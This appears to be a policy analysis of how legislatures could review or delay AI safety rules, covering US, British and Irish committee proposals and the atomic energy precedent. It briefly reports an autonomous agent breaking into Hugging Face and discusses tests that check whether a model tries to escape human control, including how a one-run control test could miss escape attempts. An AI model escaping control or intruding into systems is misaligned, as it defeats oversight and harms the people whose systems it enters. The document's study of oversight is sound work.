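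Court cases can last even longer. The dispute over Europe's road tests for diesel cars ran from 2016 to 2022, but manufacturers had to meet the new test limits in the meantime. A lawsuit delays protection only if a court suspends the rule or the regulator waits for the judgment.

### Shortening the wait

Committee review could partly overlap with the public comment period. If a committee received the draft when the public did, its staff could start checking the legal authority and questioning the evidence then. They would still have to review anything the regulator changed afterward, but they could use the formal review period for that and for unresolved problems.

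A legislature could also let a rule take effect before review, as Britain and Australia often do. This suits rules that add protection, because the public is protected while members examine the text. Developers might spend money complying with a rule that legislators later cancel, but that is usually easier to accept than a gap in protection. The approach is much less suitable for rules that remove protection. If a higher threshold exempted a developer that then published a model's weights, canceling the rule would not undo the release.

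If a rule has to wait for committee review, the legislature can limit the delay by setting a deadline after which the rule takes effect unless the committee objects. A committee with no concerns can approve the rule earlier. But a busy committee may let a bad rule through without reading it, so the legislature might prefer to require a vote on rules that loosen safety requirements.

As another compromise, a regulator could put a provisional protective rule into force for a year while a committee reviews the permanent version, using evidence from the provisional rule's first months. The provisional rule has to last longer than the process for replacing it, or there will be a gap in protection, as can happen with emergency rules in Illinois. An expiry date is safer on a rule that relaxes duties, because the old duties return if nobody acts.

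A legislature could create a faster process for updating thresholds. For example, a committee might get only 15 days to review a change if the regulator set the new number using a method that legislators had already reviewed. This would save time but could leave too little for new tests, because METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model. The regulator would have to run the tests before the 15 days began.

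Legislators could approve a formula that moved a threshold automatically, but tying it to an outside index would give the index's maintainer influence over the law. Epoch AI periodically recalculates its index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can slightly change old scores. It has also changed the underlying statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A developer could therefore gain or lose legal duties without any change to its model or any decision by the regulator.

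The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let some tests change without a new rule. Applicants for a verifier's license would have to explain how their benchmarks and methods will keep pace with frontier models, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if advances in technology make those methods obsolete. Verifiers could then update a test within weeks, without committee review.

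## Proposals for legislative oversight of AI safety

Legislators in the United States, Britain and Ireland have proposed or created several bodies to oversee AI. These bodies would mostly hold hearings, take expert advice and recommend laws. As their sponsors describe them, none could delay or block a safety rule. The strongest precedent for a more powerful committee is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw American nuclear policy from 1946 to 1977.

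### Hearings and investigations

Congress can hold hearings without a new law or committee. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that members of Congress have promised for 2027. Entries from late November concern Google's dealings with schools, Nvidia chips that ended up in China, and tech companies' work for the Department of Homeland Security. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Such an inquiry could show that a reporting rule is necessary, but members would still have to judge the rule itself.

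A general hearing on AI can also cover too many topics to examine any of them closely. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable that April. Members raised chatbots that handle government data, AI-generated pornography, the technology's energy use and the possibility that a military system would refuse on moral grounds to let troops use lethal force. One asked the panel whether the country was engineering its own destruction, and another asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

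In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why AI systems malfunction or are compromised, and to advise Congress. But a caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so it depends on what companies choose to tell it.

### A House panel, a Senate committee or a joint committee

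Proposals for a dedicated AI committee predate the 2026 election. Obernolte, who had led a bipartisan task force that published a legislative road map in December 2024, told Axios (2025) that he was pushing for a House select committee. He said existing committees were resisting because they thought he wanted to take their jurisdiction.

House Democrats formed a party commission on AI in December 2025. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025) announced that Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, would be ex officio co-chairs. This connected the commission to two powerful committees, but it had no formal authority and no Republican members.

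In the Senate, Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked party leaders on September 9, 2026 for a bipartisan select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on September 24. According to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), Luján's proposed committee would hold hearings, recommend policy, coordinate the Senate's work on AI and bring in technical expertise. Luján wrote in his letter that it would "complement, not displace" existing committees. The letter did not specify the committee's membership or jurisdiction, which would largely determine whether it could question a regulator about a particular rule.

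Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado then asked both candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to support a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Van Hollen replied that Congress needed a joint committee, which would have members from both chambers.

Van Hollen's letter of November 23 gave more detail. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that the joint committee would develop bipartisan legislation with advice from a range of experts, while existing committees would oversee the industry. Van Hollen also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Under this division, the existing committees would probably still be the ones to question regulators about AI rules, and the revived office might help them more than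 the new committee would.

Schumer defeated Van Hollen 38 to 12 on December 1, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. Schumer had not said whether he supported a joint committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined as recently as October to rule out a select panel in the House. On December 4, AP reported that lawmakers had still not decided whether to create a new Senate committee.

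### Why committee chairs object

Lau and colleagues cite a November report by Semafor that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Some senators have similar doubts. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, told reporters he would want to see the specifics.

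Committee chairs have an interest in keeping their power, but they can also argue that existing committees have staff and can send bills to the floor. A select committee without that authority could spend two years on hearings and produce another report. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that earlier AI working groups and committees produced only basic proposals and road maps. In 2024, for example, a bipartisan Senate group formed by Schumer recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years. Hickenlooper conceded that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything".

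The case for a dedicated committee is that existing committees divide AI between them, and within each one it has to compete with other subjects for attention. Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, told FedScoop that AI would be a priority, along with quantum technology and fusion (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). She also plans to investigate canceled research grants, withheld science funding and the reorganization of the Environmental Protection Agency.

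A single committee would give companies one group of members to lobby. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* cites a review of campaign finance records by the news outlet The Lever, which found that the leaders of the House Democratic commission had received outsized support from AI investors, executives and political committees. One of those committees, Leading the Future, endorsed co-chair Josh Gottheimer and spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, in a congressional primary.

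Donations do not prove influence, and they had no clear effect in Hall and Miler's study of the smog and soot dispute. But that study did not measure how legislators respond to a campaign against another politician, and a legislator who has never received industry money may still notice what happened to Bores.

In *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, Bolden writes that more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give committee chairs only to members who refuse money from tech super PACs. The groups also want chairs who favor binding AI rules and oppose overriding stronger state laws. Refusing the money would protect a chair's independence, but if chairs were also selected for their policy views, a company that disliked the committee's findings could dismiss them as decided in advance.

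### British proposals for earlier scrutiny

Britain's government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by June 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so. British proposals have therefore focused on how Parliament should prepare a law. On June 4, the House of Lords spent an hour on the subject, which left most speakers about two minutes each.

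Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, proposed that a cross-party committee of both Houses take evidence on a draft AI bill before Parliament formally considered it, according to Hansard (2026). He had served on a similar committee for the Communications Act 2003. The proposed committee would examine the parent statute, when members could still change who writes the rules, what the rules must cover and how Parliament will review them. They can usually only accept or reject a later statutory instrument.

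U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. However, Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A legislative committee might catch this kind of gap by comparing a bill's definitions with the event that prompted it.

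Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, proposed making the AI Security Institute, a government unit that tests advanced models, an independent statutory body. It would advise Parliament as well as ministers, and a future government could not close it quickly. Tarassenko also suggested that ministers might act on its advice through "Henry VIII powers", which let them amend acts of Parliament by regulation. This would be quick but would leave Parliament heavily dependent on one institute's judgment.

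Baroness Harding, a Conservative, preferred a commission modeled on the Warnock committee on human fertilisation and embryology. That committee produced a durable settlement on a subject where moral and scientific questions overlapped, but the government appointed it in 1982 and Parliament did not legislate until 1990. Lord Harper, a minister in the previous government, warned against repeating the long debate over the Online Safety Act.

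The Joint Committee on Human Rights also looked at what regulators could do without a new law. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which British regulators could stop the deployment of a dangerous AI system. Narayan mentioned legal conditions on automated decisions but said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release, according to the uncorrected transcript in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He added that the AI Security Institute works with developers to assess models before release. Chakrabarti contrasted AI with medicines, which need approval before release, but Narayan thought AI was more like the internet.

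In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which would give a parliamentary committee one body to question and one set of rules to read. The government was relying on existing regulators instead, and in January had asked 19 of them for plans to enable safe innovation. In the June debate, the minister Baroness Lloyd defended this approach, saying that AI has too many uses for one regulator and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. Lord Holmes, who opened the debate, asked her what would happen in a field that had no competent regulator.

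Ireland's parliament already has a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which published its first interim report on December 16, 2025. The report made 85 recommendations, including measures on the bodies that will govern AI (Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report* (2025)). Irish legislators can influence how their country enforces the EU's AI Act. If the committee disliked a new computing threshold, it could press Irish ministers to object in the Council.

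### The absence of a delay or veto power

| Power | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Hearings and reports | Investigations promised by members of the incoming Democratic majority |
| Dedicated committee | A Senate select committee (Gallego, Luján, Hickenlooper), a joint committee (Van Hollen) or a House select panel; Ireland already has a committee |
| Consultation before a law or rule | A pre-legislative committee of both British Houses (McNally); a statutory institute to advise Parliament (Tarassenko) |
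| Delay | None of these |
| Veto | None of these |

Most of the sponsors want to pass safety laws, so they have little reason to add a way to delay the resulting rules. Demand for a delay or veto may come later, when a regulator proposes a rule that a company or a group of legislators dislikes.

Who would benefit from a delay in writing safety rules depends on the law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would write safety rules for advanced systems. AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that development of the most advanced systems would pause until those rules were in place. A committee that delayed the rules would prolong the pause, so AI companies would want quick approval and people who wanted to stop AI development would have a reason to lobby for delay.

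### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons program and later licensed civilian reactors. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. It handled nearly all atomic energy bills and could send them to the floor of both chambers, a power that joint committees normally lack.

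The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed", so officials had to volunteer information instead of waiting for members to ask the right question. The committee hired its own staff, who could see secret documents after the FBI had investigated them. This access created security risks. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on a train, after committee staff had prepared it and sent it to him for comment.

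A dispute over Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, tested the right to information in 1956. The commission's safety advisers thought there was not yet enough evidence that the reactor could operate safely at the site. The commission approved construction anyway and resisted publishing the advisers' report. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint committee, protested. The next year Congress required the advisers to review every application for a power reactor and publish their conclusions. Anderson could demand that the public see the advisers' findings without having to settle the engineering question himself. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

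The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could also influence decisions before they took effect. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to send the committee certain decisions and then wait, usually for 30 days while Congress was in session. The committee could shorten or waive the wait but not extend it. These decisions included adding a material to the legal category of "special nuclear material", which the government controlled closely. This was similar to lowering a computing threshold so that an AI law covers more models.

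The most famous use of the waiting period arose from a partisan dispute over public and private power that had little to do with nuclear science. In November 1954 the committee's Republican majority waived the period for the Dixon-Yates contract, under which private companies would build a plant to supply electricity in the region of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility. After Democrats took control of Congress in January, the committee voted to withdraw the waiver.

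The committee's control over money mattered more. From 1963, the commission's whole budget needed a yearly authorization bill, which the committee wrote. This gave members great influence without a committee veto, since both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. In a book published that year, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged the committee probably the most powerful in the history of Congress.

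Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used much of their power to promote nuclear energy. They pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to build more weapons and develop reactors faster. Some represented places that depended on the program. Senator Clinton Anderson's state, New Mexico, had the Los Alamos laboratory. The 1957 law that strengthened the commission's safety advisers also limited the industry's liability for a reactor accident to $560 million. By the early 1970s, critics of reactor safety regarded the committee and the commission as partners. Congress separated safety regulation from promotion in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977.

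An AI committee could develop the same loyalty if its members spent years with the same companies and took credit for the industry's growth. The right to information would also be less useful to it. As Baroness Alexander observed in the June debate, early nuclear research took place in government laboratories, whereas private companies develop AI. A regulator can tell legislators only what it learns from developers, so an AI statute would also have to require developers to share their test results with the regulator.

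### One testing rule before three committees

Suppose a federal regulator drafts minimum tests that a developer must run before releasing a frontier model. The tests check whether the model gives substantial help with biological weapons, can carry out a serious cyberattack or tries to escape human control. The draft has three flaws:

- It does not define "substantial help".
- It applies only to public release, although the parent statute also covers models that a company uses internally.
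- It requires only one run of the control test.

A careful lawyer could find the first two. The third takes some statistics. If a model tries to escape in a share p of test runs, and each run is independent, the chance of seeing at least one attempt in n runs is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model tries to escape in 5% of runs, a control test has a 5% chance of catching it with one run and about a 95% chance with sixty. If the test finds no escape attempt, a summary could accurately state that the model passed, whether the test used one run or sixty.

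The figures in the table are invented. They are based on an expected cost to the public of $500,000 for each day without the tests and an advisory committee that employs ten specialists at $250,000 a year each.

| Committee | What it could catch | Cost | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, with expert staff | All three flaws, if staff see the test data | $2.5 million a year | A regulator that ignores the advice; companies that control the data |
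| One delay of 60 days | Whatever its staff or witnesses find | $30 million each time it delays the rule | A company about to release a model |
| Committee veto | Whatever its staff or witnesses find | About $183 million if a replacement takes a year | Anyone who can win a majority of the committee |

The advisory committee would publish its report before public comment closed, so it would add no delay. The regulator would have to answer each criticism in writing. At these figures, a year of expert staff costs as much as five days without the tests. The proposal's weakness is that the regulator could reject the committee's advice and keep the single run. The state of the science would also limit what the staff could conclude. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, Khan (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss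 of control. The staff could show that one run was too few, but they might not know whether 60 runs of the same test would measure the right thing.

The power to delay a rule once would give the committee more influence over the regulator, which might agree to repeat the control test and define its terms to avoid losing 60 days. The delay would most benefit a company about to release a model. If a rule due to take effect on March 1 was delayed until April 30, a developer could release a model untested on April 10. The legislature could close this gap by requiring any model released in the meantime to undergo the tests once the delay ended. It could also require the committee to publish the specific flaw it wanted the regulator to fix. In Congress, a fixed wait for every such rule would be easier to defend as constitutional than a delay that a committee could choose to impose.

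A veto could force the regulator to correct all three flaws, but it would not help members find them, and the public could lose the two tests that worked. Opponents could also bargain using only the threat of a veto. For example, a company could ask friendly members to block the rule unless the regulator left internal use out, which would turn an accidental gap into a concession. On an 18-member committee like the one for atomic energy, a veto would take ten votes if everyone were present. If ten members made a quorum and a majority of those present could act, it could take as few as six.

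Congress could not give a committee a veto over a regulator's testing rules, but some states could, and Britain's Parliament could create one by statute. Supporters of strict rules, as well as opponents, might want the veto because it would keep the biological weapons test in force, at the developers' expense, if a later regulator proposed to drop it. A legislature could limit the veto to rules that remove or weaken a test, but members would then have to agree on which changes weaken it. They might disagree, for example, about replacing 60 runs of an old test with 20 runs of a better one.
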